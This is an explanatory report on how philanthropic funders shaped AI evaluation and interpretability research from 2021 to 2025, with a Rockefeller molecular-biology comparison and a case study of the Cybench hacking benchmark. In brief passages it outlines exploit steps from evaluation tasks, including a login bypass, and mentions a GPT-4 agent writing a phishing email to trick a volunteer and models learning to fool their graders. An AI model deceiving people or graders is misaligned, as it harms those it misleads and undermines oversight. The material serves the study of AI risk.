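# Did philanthropy create AI evaluations and interpretability research? Funding and field growth, 2021 to 2025

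## What are AI evaluations and interpretability, and who was paying for them in 2021?

AI evaluations and interpretability are two branches of AI safety research, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Evaluators test what a model can do or tends to do. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to explain its behaviour. In 2021 few people worked in either field. By 2025 both had specialist organizations, training programmes and regular funding, and a handful of philanthropists had paid for much of this growth. Whether their money caused it is harder to establish, and depends partly on what existed before they began funding the work.

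The evaluations in this report are mostly dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks or acting autonomously beyond human control. To test whether a model can break into a computer, for example, an evaluator might give it a command line on one virtual machine and tell it that a second machine on the same network holds a file with a secret string of text. The model has to scan the second machine for open services, recognise one with a known flaw, exploit the flaw to get in, raise its own access rights and read the file. A program then checks the string. Because the task has several steps, the evaluator can also record how far the model got before it failed. Success is fairly solid evidence that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it does not, since the model might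 have got further with better instructions or tools.

Interpretability is the study of how a model works internally. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers before it produces the next word. Researchers search these activations for features, which are patterns that represent something a person can recognise, such as a place or a tone of voice. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, traced how one of its models named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that features for Texas were active between the question and the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento, which showed that the Texas features had helped to produce the original answer rather than merely accompanying it.

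### The two fields before the grants

Interpretability already had a research programme by 2020. At Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, Chris Olah and colleagues had made pictures of what individual neurons in image-recognition networks respond to. Olah continued that work at OpenAI, and from March 2020 the online journal Distill published the results in a series of articles called "Circuits". The articles described small groups of connected neurons that do a recognisable job. For example, neurons that detect windows, car bodies and wheels feed into a neuron that detects cars. University groups were doing related work. At MIT, David Bau and colleagues had been matching single neurons to visual concepts since 2017.

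In 2021 Olah and several other OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic. Distill, the field's main journal, went on hiatus that July. In December Anthropic's new interpretability team published its first attempt to extend the Circuits approach from images to small language models. The researchers could explain some attention heads, the parts that move information from one word to another, but not yet individual neurons.

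Dangerous-capability testing had much less earlier work to build on. The many existing benchmarks mostly measured language skills, knowledge or how often a model repeated common falsehoods. OpenAI examined the hazards of its own code-writing model, Codex, in 2021. Outside the companies, hardly anyone worked mainly on testing models for dangerous abilities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists Beth Barnes as one of six people who advised donors on that round of grants. She later founded METR, one of the best-known independent evaluation groups.

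### The funders and their scale

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety throughout the period. It recommends grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, pays most of them. Grants from its AI-risk programme totalled $64.1 million in 2021, according to the resolution of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area* (tetraspace, 2021). Forecasters there had expected about $50 million. *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* (Karnofsky and Berger) reports that Open Philanthropy recommended over $400 million across all its causes that year, so AI risk made up at most 16 percent.

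Little of the $64.1 million appears to have gone to either field. About $11 million was a five-year grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which works mainly on how machines can learn what people want. Another $8.79 million went to Redwood Research, which Good Ventures described as "a new research institution" for AI alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Smaller grants in the foundation's database for October and November 2021 paid for adversarial robustness research at the University of Washington ($730,000), work on misaligned language models ($425,800) and an AI project at the Mila institute in Montreal ($237,931). None of these grants has interpretability or dangerous capabilities in its title, but titles are only a rough guide because a group with general support can spend it on interpretability.

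The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) came second. SFF, which calls itself a "virtual fund", organizes applications and advice, while donors, chiefly the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, decide what to give. It began in 2019 with about $2 million. By its second round of 2021, it expected to distribute $8 million to $12 million, though not all for AI, according to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021).

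The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made much smaller grants, often to individuals who wanted a few months to retrain or try out an idea. It spent $1.4 million in 2020. The payout report *May 2021* (EA Funds, 2021) listed another $1.65 million in grants and projected $3 million to $8 million for the year. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) listed 18 more grants worth $982,469. Stephen McAleese compiled grant databases for *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* and found a median AI safety grant of $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, $100,000 at SFF and $25,000 at the LTFF.

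The fourth funder, the FTX Future Fund, did not yet exist in 2021. It opened in February 2022 with wealth from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and McAleese estimates that it gave about $32 million to AI safety by August. FTX went bankrupt that November.

AI companies raised much larger sums. Anthropic's first funding round, in May 2021, brought in $124 million, almost twice what Open Philanthropy granted for all AI-risk work that year. Tallinn led the round and Moskovitz took part, so both philanthropists were also investors. Companies spend such money on building models as well as on safety research, and they seldom publish the split. McAleese estimated safety spending for a slightly later date by multiplying the size of each company's safety team by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover overheads. This gave a total of about $32 million a year for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic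 and the start-up Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF together spent about $80 million on AI safety by the same author's count, two and a half times the estimate for companies. That comparison probably overstates the philanthropists' share, since the company estimate uses a rule of thumb based on salaries and misses much of what companies spend on computing. It also covers AI safety as a whole. Companies very likely spent more than philanthropists on interpretability in 2021, because the field's best-known researchers drew company salaries.

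### How a funder steers, and how a grant gets paid

A funder who wants more of some kind of research has three main ways to get it. It can publish a request for proposals (RFP), which describes the work it wants and invites anyone eligible to apply. It can make a targeted grant to a person or group it has picked, without an open call. Or it can do organization-building, which means giving a new group the start-up money or general support it needs to exist. In an RFP, the funder sets the topic and largely leaves the choice of project to applicants, whereas with general support it chooses the people and lets them decide the topic. The categories overlap, since most organization-building grants are also targeted.

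Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals on alignment research let applicants ask for up to $1 million over two years, with proposals due on January 10, 2022. Beckstead and Bergal, who wrote the call, planned to screen proposals by late February, question or interview the applicants who passed, and make final decisions by late March. Grantees then had to submit a three-page progress report every six months. Open Philanthropy committed $14.5 million to the selected projects in April 2022, nearly half a year after the call, and any resulting papers would come later.

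Open Philanthropy's staff usually find grantees through their own research rather than through applications, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). One of them investigates the candidate, colleagues sign off, and the recommendation goes to the donor. This procedure has become much lighter. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI grantmaking wrote that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Redwood Research is the clearest case of the funder building an organization. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that the funder helped Redwood get started and still finances it.

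SFF uses a more unusual method called the S-Process. For each application, outside advisers estimate the value of each additional dollar. Tallinn specifies how much he wants to defer to each adviser, and software combines these inputs into proposed amounts, which he can adjust. The announced totals can include money that a grantee will receive only if other donors give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $548,000 for METR, of which $120,000 was an advance that SFF had awarded before the round ended and $428,000 was a pledge to match other donors' gifts.

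### The main funding events, 2021 to 2025

The figures for the 2021 and 2024 grants in the table come from Good Ventures' database. McAleese compiled the figures for the Future Fund total, the EleutherAI grant, and the 2023 government and company pledges.

| Date | Funder | Event |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $8.79 million to start up Redwood Research |
| January 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Alignment RFP closes; $14.5 million follows in April |
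| February 2022 | FTX Future Fund | Opens; about $32 million to AI safety by August |
| August 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $10.7 million more to Redwood Research |
| November 2022 | FTX Future Fund | Closes when FTX goes bankrupt |
| April 2023 | UK government | £100 million for a taskforce that became the AI Security Institute |
| October 2023 | Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) | $10 million AI Safety Fund, mainly for evaluations and red-teaming |
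| November 2023 | Open Philanthropy | RFP for benchmarks of AI agents; $2.6 million to EleutherAI for interpretability |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | $10 million in grants for safety research, including interpretability |
| October 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $1.72 million to the University of Maryland for a cybersecurity benchmark |
| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy | RFP for technical AI safety research, about $40 million |
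| 2025 | SFF | $34.3 million recommended in one round, across all its causes |
| Late 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Becomes Coefficient Giving; $351 million committed in the year to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |

*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counted five new grantmakers that started in 2023. Four of them planned to give a combined $8.5 million to $9.7 million, but it was unclear how much of that was new money, since some of it came from donors, such as Tallinn, who were already giving elsewhere.

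### Where the published totals disagree

Estimates for the same funder in the same year can differ by a factor of more than two. For Open Philanthropy in 2024, commenters on McAleese's overview posted one table projecting $80 million and another showing $63.6 million. The funder itself, now called Coefficient Giving, gives $168 million. Much of the gap is probably due to definitions, because the funder's figure includes security and fieldbuilding, such as courses and fellowships, which a count based on its AI-risk grants can miss. For 2025, the funder's figure of $351 million is lower than the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s estimate of about $400 million. The *Bulletin* adds up public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, which presumably include policy work that the funder's figure leaves out.

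The LTFF's lifetime total is also uncertain. McAleese put it at about $20 million from 2017 to roughly the end of 2023. EA Funds, the fund's parent, announced the fund's closure in 2026 in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* and reported a total of more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Other estimates suggest the fund granted $3 million to $6 million a year, so two more years of grants would explain only part of the difference.

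Some money also appears in more than one funder's total. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40 percent of the LTFF's income in 2022, and Tallinn gave the LTFF $675,000 through SFF in 2021. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. McAleese subtracted Open Philanthropy's gifts to the LTFF before adding up the totals, but not everyone who compiles these figures does so. University research is even harder to count. McAleese estimates that academia contributes between $220,000 and $64 million a year, apart from the big safety funders, depending on whose work counts as AI safety. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) was meant to show funders how much money each line of research had already received, but it reports that this "proves to be hard".

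Annual totals can also mislead because funders record a multi-year grant in the year they award it. The five-year Berkeley grant therefore makes 2021 look better funded than it was for the researchers who spent the money. A $10 million difference between two years may reflect a single award. The dates of individual grants are more useful than annual totals for working out whether money came before or after a piece of research.

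## What would it mean for funders to have created a research field?

Dates can show that a grant came before a piece of research, but not that the research needed the grant. Whether it did depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the funder had not paid. "Funding created the field" can refer to at least four different counterfactuals, and evidence for one may rule out another.

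### Four meanings of "created"

Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have occurred without the funding. Estimating it means subtracting what would probably have happened anyway from what did happen. The result depends on which outcome is being considered: whether the work was done at all, when it was done, how much was done, or what kind.

The strongest claim is that the work would never have happened without the funders, so their additionality is the whole field. This is true only if no company, government or other donor would ever have paid for the work, and nobody would have done it unpaid. That is hard to believe of most research, and harder to prove, because somebody might have taken up the idea a few years later.

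A more modest claim is that without the grants, the same work would have happened later. Additionality is then the number of years by which the grants sped it up. Perhaps none of the papers a field produced by 2025 would have existed by then without the grants, but all of them would have by 2030. The grants could still be important, because a test for a dangerous ability is worth much more before companies release the models that have it.

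Funding might also have made a field larger than it would otherwise have been. If 200 people work in a field and 120 of them would have done so without the funding, then funding added 80 people, or 40 percent of the field.

Finally, the money might have changed the field's direction. Without it, the same 200 people might have spent those years making models robust to hostile inputs instead of testing them for hacking skills. In that case, the funding added no researchers but changed much of the research. It could also have reduced work on the topics that people gave up.

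Claims about timing and size are easy to confuse while a field is growing fast. Suppose a field doubles every year and has 200 researchers in 2025, but would have had 100 without the grants. The 2025 headcount fits both the claim that the grants doubled the field and the claim that they brought its growth forward by a year. These claims differ only when growth slows, because if the grants merely brought growth forward, the field would eventually have reached the same size without them.

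The answer also depends on whether one imagines removing a single funder's money or all philanthropic money. If Open Philanthropy had turned a group down, the Survival and Flourishing Fund might have paid instead. Each funder's additionality could then be small even if philanthropists together made a large difference. Replacing money that another funder has withdrawn or failed to pay is called backfilling. Even when a grant succeeds, if another donor would have supported the same group, the grant's real effect is on whatever that donor paid for instead.

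### Why grants and growth rise together

Grants and research output would probably have risen together between 2021 and 2025 even if the grants had achieved nothing. One reason is that funders try to select promising people. Suppose a funder chooses 10 of 50 applicants, and those 10 write four papers each while the other 40 write one each. If the funder is a good judge of researchers, the 10 might have written four papers each without the money, so the gap of three papers per person isn't a reliable measure of what the grants achieved.

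Describing how it enters new causes, Open Philanthropy wrote that it hoped to fund people who already had concrete ideas for spending money, or who "form concrete ideas after finding that we're open to such grants". Funding is likely to make much more difference to what the second group does, but a grants database lists both groups in the same way.

Funding and research can also grow together because both respond to the same news. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Students looking for a topic, companies hiring safety staff and donors setting budgets all saw what the models could do. The British government's AI taskforce, Open Philanthropy's call for agent benchmarks and several new grantmakers all date from 2023. Some of the research that followed would surely have appeared even if philanthropists had frozen their budgets that year.

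Growth can also attract money. A funder that notices a run of good papers may open a call for more, and a chart of annual totals will not show whether the growth or the funding came first. Another possible explanation is therefore researcher momentum, meaning that results, tools, talent and interest would have kept the field growing without the funder in question. Under this explanation, researchers would still have needed salaries, but someone else would have paid them.

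### What one would expect to see

These explanations lead to different predictions about the order of events, where the ideas came from, how groups without grants fared, and what happens when a funder suddenly disappears.

| If this is true | Order of events | Origin of ideas | Unfunded groups | After a funding shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work would never have happened | No comparable work anywhere before the grants | The funder, or people it drew to the topic | Drop the topic, and nobody else takes it up | Work stops for good |
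| It would have happened later | Isolated early attempts, then a faster pace soon after the grants | Already in circulation, but short of money | Reach similar results some years behind | Work pauses, then recovers |
| It would have been smaller | First results come before the grants, most of the hiring after | Mostly researchers | Carry on, but stay small or lose staff | Headcount falls and stays lower |
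| It would have taken another direction | Topics shift after the funder announces its interests | The funder's call describes work few had proposed | Keep to other topics | Researchers drift back to other topics |
| Researcher momentum explains the growth | Growth starts before the grants and does not speed up after them | Researchers, whose work the funder then cites | Grow about as fast as funded ones | Little lasting change |

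The order of events is the easiest of these to establish and probably the least informative. A funder whose first grant came after the first paper may still have paid for the next fifty, and an earlier grant may have gone to someone who was about to write that first paper anyway. The origin of the ideas is slightly more informative, but funders usually consult researchers before writing a call for proposals, so a topic that seems to come from the funder may have come from a future grantee.

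Unfunded groups make a useful comparison only if they resemble the funded ones, and funders rejected many of them for a reason. Statistical designs can remove part of this difference. They help less when unfunded groups benefit indirectly from the grants, for instance by using software that a grantee released. Such groups may do well because of the funding, so the comparison would understate its effect.

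A funding shock is most informative when its cause is unrelated to the quality of the research, as when a donor goes bankrupt. It is then close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes funding for some groups and not others. But a field may recover quickly only because another donor replaced the lost money. The field's age also matters, since an established field with several employers can survive a loss that would have ended it in its first year.

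### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

Historians have argued for decades about a similar case, the Rockefeller Foundation's support for what became molecular biology. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the foundation with "almost singlehandedly rooting this new field". A forum post, *A report on scientific branch creation*, gives most of the credit to one Rockefeller official, Warren Weaver.

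Weaver, a mathematician by training, became head of the foundation's natural sciences division in 1932. He thought biologists could make faster progress with the tools of physics and chemistry. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, his programme ran from 1933 to 1951, with major grants to the California Institute of Technology and the universities of Copenhagen and Uppsala. He first used the name "molecular biology" for this work in 1938.

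Weaver was an unusually active funder. Until the late 1920s the Rockefeller boards had mostly given universities money for buildings and endowments and let them decide what to study. *The Management of Science* (Kohler 1976) describes how Weaver instead chose individual projects, found people to carry them out and often influenced their plans. A typical grant was about $6,700 a year for three years. Grants usually paid for physical scientists and biologists to apply a new technique together. For example, one grant supported Niels Bohr, George von Hevesy and August Krogh in using radioactive isotopes to study physiology. By the end of 1934 Weaver had selected 39 projects, 16 of them in biochemistry and biophysics.

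Kohler's evidence is strongest on the direction of research. Few of Weaver's biochemistry grants went to biochemists in the usual sense, and the discipline's older American leaders were conspicuously absent from the recipients. By the late 1930s, a new generation of biochemists, many of whom had come through the Rockefeller programme, knew how to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge, which separates large molecules by spinning them very fast.

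Kohler gives much less support to the idea that the field would not have existed without the foundation. He finds "nothing novel" in Weaver's conception, which reformers in genetics, embryology and hormone research were already promoting. Weaver also preferred fields with some past success and obvious potential. In 1938 the foundation was unwilling to build up biophysics, which would have needed new professorships, laboratories and recruits. A funder that avoids the fields hardest to start will tend to have a good record of starting fields. But Weaver did consider what would happen without his funding, since he mostly stayed out of nutrition because government agencies and drug companies already paid for it.

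The choice of field was partly luck, which makes the case more informative. Weaver's predecessor, the plant physiologist Herman Spoehr, had wanted to support the basic science behind agriculture and forestry, but he resigned in 1931 after less than a year. Had he stayed, the money might well have gone there instead. To that extent, molecular biology received it for reasons unrelated to the field's own prospects. Kohler calls the choice a matter of historical contingency, but he attributes it both to Weaver's preferences and to Weaver's assessment of current scientific interests, which means the field was also selected partly for the interest scientists already had in it.

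In 1936 Weaver assessed the additionality of his own programme and admitted that a considerable part of the money had only added to the quantity of research in his chosen fields. He also pointed to projects and changes of interest "which would not have occurred if this program had not been followed", and named the work of Linus Pauling, Bohr and several others as the best evidence. His admission is more persuasive than his claim of success because he was reporting on his own programme.

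Others at the foundation worried that its money had too much influence over what scientists studied. Raymond Fosdick, a trustee who later became its president, warned in 1934 that if a foundation announced an interest in astronomy, plenty of institutions would develop a zeal for it. Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute for medical research, feared that scientists would choose topics to get grants rather than out of real interest. Both men assumed that funding changes what scientists study. But some institutions might only rename existing projects, which would make the field look larger without adding any research.

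In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am attacked the view that Rockefeller policy had been central to the rise of molecular biology. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) sets out her argument and the debate that followed. Abir-Am accepted that the foundation was one of the steadiest sources of money from 1930 to 1960, and that it sped up the move towards studying life through molecules. She denied that this made it important to the emergence of molecular biology as a discipline in the 1960s. She argued that the policy had mainly brought physicists' instruments into biology, and called this a kind of colonization. In terms of the four claims, she accepted that the foundation affected timing but not that it built the discipline.

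Four historians published replies in 1984. Edward Yoxen doubted that the transfer of techniques was central to the programme. He thought the foundation had helped to select problems and methods, and had tried to change what counted as an explanation in biology. John Fuerst argued similarly that physics had supplied many of the new field's problems as well as its tools. Ditta Bartels asked whether the funding policy had succeeded at all. Robert Olby defended Weaver's support for Pauling and the crystallographer William Astbury. Abir-Am answered that Yoxen and Fuerst had mistaken the foundation's philosophy for its practice. In practice, Abir-Am argued, its officers had funded the transfer of techniques, whatever they believed about reducing biology to physics.

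Much of this disagreement depends on which field people have in mind. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, separates the broad, instrument-led research that Weaver named in 1938 from the narrower study in the 1950s of how DNA carries the information for making proteins. In the 1930s and 1940s, most researchers thought that genes were made of protein. Weaver has a good claim to have shaped the broad programme, and a less direct claim to have shaped the field that grew out of the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953. But Olby was unconvinced by part of Abir-Am's case, that the instrument-led work had lacked biological ways of thinking.

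García Deister uses one famous result to test where ideas came from. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, published a model of how bacteria switch genes on and off. Gene regulation was not on the list of central problems in biology that Pauling sent the foundation in 1945, with a request for $6 million over 15 years, though historians often treat it as one of the fundamental problems the foundation set out to solve. Jacob and Monod had been working on different questions, on different floors, when they noticed in the 1950s that their results might have a common explanation. The foundation's contribution was equipment. This is good evidence that the foundation did not choose the problem, though the equipment may have helped them find the answer sooner.

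No funding shock shows how much the field depended on the foundation. Weaver planned the foundation's exit himself, and by the 1950s government and industry were funding molecular biology on a larger scale. The Archive Center says the field's rapid progress had attracted them. García Deister, drawing on the historian Susan Wright, gives more weight to the Second World War, which brought government money into science generally and pushed private foundations aside. If Wright is right, much of the later money would have come anyway, and the foundation mainly gave the field a head start. The early grants also deserve some credit for the later growth if the Archive Center's explanation is correct, but the center keeps the foundation's own records and may be inclined to view it generously.

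The evidence is much more consistent with funding having redirected research and sped it up somewhat than with funding having created a field from nothing. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* reports a similar judgment among historians, that the foundation played "a vital role" in creating the conditions for molecular biology.

### What other fields can add

Open Philanthropy looked for lessons in this kind of history before it made most of its grants to AI safety. In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, published *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a set of short histories. He concluded that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as fellowships, conferences, research centres and requests for proposals, and that these methods often work. He also found that fields differ greatly in how much of their growth came from deliberate effort rather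 than outside events.

Bioethics was the case Muehlhauser studied most closely. Philanthropists and other funders spent roughly $10 million to $20 million on it from the late 1960s through the 1970s, partly on two new institutes. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools did, and many instructors used a textbook by early hires at one of the institutes. Muehlhauser had the impression that the field would have grown much more slowly without its early funders, but said it was hard to know for sure.

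Outside conditions also helped. In the account he found most convincing, American doctors' organizations had largely stopped making authoritative statements about ethics, and courts and officials needed another source of advice. In Europe, medical societies kept their authority and bioethicists remained less important. This suggests that the American funders were meeting a demand they had not created. Through the textbook, they may have had more influence over how the new experts thought than over whether anyone took on the advisory role.

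Muehlhauser was more confident about geriatrics, the medical care of older people. The John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million in the field by 2012, and he saw "little doubt" that the American field would otherwise have grown much more slowly. But the field already had journals, textbooks and professional societies when the foundation arrived in the early 1980s. In both cases his claim is about how fast the field grew, and neither history shows that the field would never have existed without the funding.

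Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal questions, already had momentum before the John M. Olin Foundation, its largest funder, became involved. The foundation learned about the subject from Henry Manne, a law professor who raised money for seminars and centres. It then led the funding for more than a decade, paying for programmes at a series of elite law schools. The ideas came from academics, and the money probably made the field larger and more permanent.

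Some of the histories are evidence against funders' importance. Foundations gave start-up money to many environmental groups, but Muehlhauser judged that grassroots support did more to drive the movement. Philanthropists sustained cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) for decades, but neither grew much. He suggests that advocates of both alienated scientists in neighbouring fields by seeking publicity before they had done much technical work. The technologies central to both fields may also have been infeasible.

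These cases show that money can help a young field but is not always enough. They cannot show how often it works, because Muehlhauser looked for fields that resembled early AI-risk research and had good written histories, and historians write more about fields that succeeded. He also searched *The Almanac of American Philanthropy*, which contains many success stories. He warned that his impressions of every case except bioethics were especially likely to be wrong. A better estimate would require listing every field that a group of foundations decided to build in a given decade and studying the ones that failed as closely as the ones that grew.

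## Did calls for proposals bring dangerous-capability benchmarks into being?

Open Philanthropy first offered money for measuring dangerous abilities in late 2021, two years before the call behind its best-known benchmarks. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, wrote one strand of that year's alignment request for proposals, "Measuring and forecasting risks", with input from Beth Barnes. Most of the strand concerned models that pursue the wrong goal, for example by learning to fool the people who grade their answers. But Steinhardt also wanted researchers to track abilities that might appear suddenly as models grew, including deception, hacking and acquiring resources, all of which evaluators now test for.

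Steinhardt thought the area could use $10 million or more. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients from the whole request for proposals, only two in measuring and forecasting: David McAllester at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and Michael Wellman at the University of Michigan. Open Philanthropy had capped proposals at $1 million, so the two probably received no more than $2 million in total at first. Later additions raised the total for all areas to $16.6 million.

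The list includes only the winners, so it doesn't show whether few good proposals arrived or the funder preferred other topics. Either way, advertising the work was not enough to start a field. Evaluators also had little to test in 2021, because models could rarely finish a task that took several steps.

### What the 2023 call asked for

By November 2023, eight months after GPT-4's release, programmers were connecting it to web browsers and command lines. That month Ajeya Cotra, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants for research to clarify AI risks, announced two calls in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (2023). The larger one was for benchmarks of AI agents. An agent here is a language model plus a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, returns the results and keeps a record of both.

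Open Philanthropy invited proposals from academics, nonprofits and individuals, and was willing to fund particular projects inside companies. It expected to give $300,000 to $3 million over six months to two years, including the cost of running the models. Each project had to produce a set of tasks in which an agent acts on an outside environment, such as a virtual machine or the internet, and report at least one agent's scores on them. Projects to build better agents were ineligible. Question sets for chatbots and tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests were also ineligible, because the funder wanted to know how well an agent performs when it does not refuse.

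Experts disagreed widely about what agents would soon be able to do. Some expected them to outperform human professionals at almost every task within five to twenty years, while others expected modest effects on a few industries. Existing benchmarks could not resolve this disagreement. Most consisted of self-contained questions, some had agents play games, and most of the rest tested simple tasks on the web. Even perfect scores on all of them might not show whether an agent could do a job or carry out a serious crime.

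Open Philanthropy therefore gave priority to three properties, which it called the "three Cs":

- **Construct validity** is how closely a test measures what its makers want to measure. Here that was the effect agents would soon have on the real world, so the funder preferred tasks from real professions to games.
- **Consequential tasks** are ones that would clearly matter if an agent could do them. The hardest tasks in each benchmark were supposed to take a human expert at least a few hours.
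- **A continuous scale** lets scores rise gradually as models improve. On several recent benchmarks, scores had jumped from under 10 percent to over 50 percent, which gives little warning. Partial credit makes such jumps less likely, as does a range of tasks from easy to very hard.

The companion call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on the real-world impacts of language models, covered research that did not fit this format, such as opinion polls, expert forecasts, and randomized trials of whether AI tools make workers faster. It closed in May 2024 after $2 million in grants. The benchmark call closed that July after $25 million in grants.

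### Where the ideas came from

Open Philanthropy took much of this specification from existing work. Its examples of eligible projects included WebArena, which gives agents tasks on realistic copies of websites; GAIA, whose questions require web search and other tools; and MLAgentBench, in which agents run machine-learning experiments. It also listed a task suite from ARC Evals, the group that became METR. ARC Evals could not apply to the call because Cotra was married to the head of its parent organization. Another example came from Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, the company's rules for handling more capable models. None of these projects depended on money from the call.

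Open Philanthropy's standard for difficulty also had a precedent in Anthropic's planned tasks, which would take a domain expert roughly two to eight hours. Open Philanthropy wanted the hardest task in each benchmark to be at least as consequential as those. ARC Evals had marked each attempt complete, partially complete or incomplete. Open Philanthropy suggested finer grading, because an agent might take hundreds of actions in one attempt. For example, a GPT-4 agent that tried to trick a volunteer with a fake email researched its target and wrote a reasonable message, but its fake web page looked unconvincing. A finer scale could give credit for the first two steps.

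The call turned scattered examples into a common standard and paid many more people to meet it. It also suggested topics. *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, the slides for Open Philanthropy's November 2023 webinar, proposed hacking tasks ranging from a standard attack on databases to the discovery of unknown software flaws. The best-known hacking benchmark from the call appeared about nine months later.

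### Who received the money

The table lists 11 grants from the 2023 call.

| Recipient and lead | Amount | Subject of the benchmark | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (Percy Liang) | $2,937,000 | Hacking | Open Philanthropy |
| New York University (Alex Leader, Dan Zhao, He He) | $2,077,350 | Hacking | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Maryland (Yizheng Chen) | $1,721,079 | Cybersecurity | Open Philanthropy |
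| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | Scientific research | Good Ventures |
| Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | AI research and development | Good Ventures |
| Princeton (Karthik Narasimhan) | $1,045,620 | Software engineering | defun |
| University of Illinois (Daniel Kang) | $800,000 | Hacking | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon (Graham Neubig) | $547,452 | Office work on the web | Open Philanthropy |
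| Cambridge (Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues) | $517,693 | Data science | Open Philanthropy |
| Straumli (Paul Bricman) | $400,000 | Hacking | Open Philanthropy |
| Forecasting Research Institute | $100,000 | Forecasting | Open Philanthropy |

These grants total $12.9 million, about half the announced $25 million, although two were awarded after the call closed and may not count towards that figure. The five cybersecurity grants make up about three-fifths of the $12.9 million. Several of the others concern ordinary professional skills, so the $25 million overstates what the funder spent on dangerous-capability evaluations in the strict sense.

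Several recipients were already building this kind of test. Liang had co-authored MLAgentBench and Neubig had co-authored WebArena, both of which Open Philanthropy cited as examples of eligible work. Narasimhan had helped create WebShop, a 2022 online-shopping benchmark that Open Philanthropy also cited. The Algorithmic Research Group had received money from Open Philanthropy in September 2023, two months before the call. Open Philanthropy can hardly take credit for bringing these people into the field, and some of them would probably have produced another benchmark without it.

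There is better evidence that the call changed what some researchers worked on. Kang and He had both received grants from the 2021 RFP, Kang for work on human feedback and He for work on making models truthful. By 2024 both were leading projects to test hacking ability. Money from the call may have redirected them, but GPT-4 had also made hacking by language models a much more promising subject than it was in 2021.

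### Cybench, from grant to government test

The Stanford grant shows most clearly how the funding and the research fit together. Good Ventures dates the award to July 2024 (*Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*). The team released its benchmark on August 19, and *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy for the work.

Cybench has 27 authors, who could not have adapted, checked and tested 40 tasks in a few weeks, so the work must have begun before the award date, though not necessarily before the call. Nearly half the tasks come from competitions held after December 2023, so the team chose at least those after the call opened. Researchers sometimes start a project while an application is pending, and award dates can lag behind a funder's decision. The prospect of a grant may therefore have prompted the project, even though the formal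 award did not. Unless Stanford used the grant to cover earlier costs, most of the $2.9 million probably paid for work after Cybench.

The idea's origin is also uncertain. According to the paper and Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*, Andy Zhang, a student, conceived and designed the project with advice from faculty. But the funder had already publicly suggested tasks that involve hacking, and Cybench's design closely matches the three Cs.

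Its tasks come from "capture the flag" contests, in which teams of security specialists race to find a secret string by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system. One task gives the agent the files of a website whose login requires a password and a one-time code. The agent has to find the username and password in one of the files, then notice that the program checking the code fails to check the type of the values it compares. If the agent sends the logical value "true" in place of a code, the site lets it in and reveals the string.

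To give partial credit, the researchers also divided tasks into steps, each with its own question, such as which file contains the password. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered four of the five questions for the website task. It misidentified the file containing the flaw but still found the secret string.

The researchers measured difficulty by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve each task in the original contest. The times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, which gave Cybench both the hours-long tasks and the gradual scale that Open Philanthropy wanted. Without the step-by-step questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 17.5 percent of tasks on a single attempt, and no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

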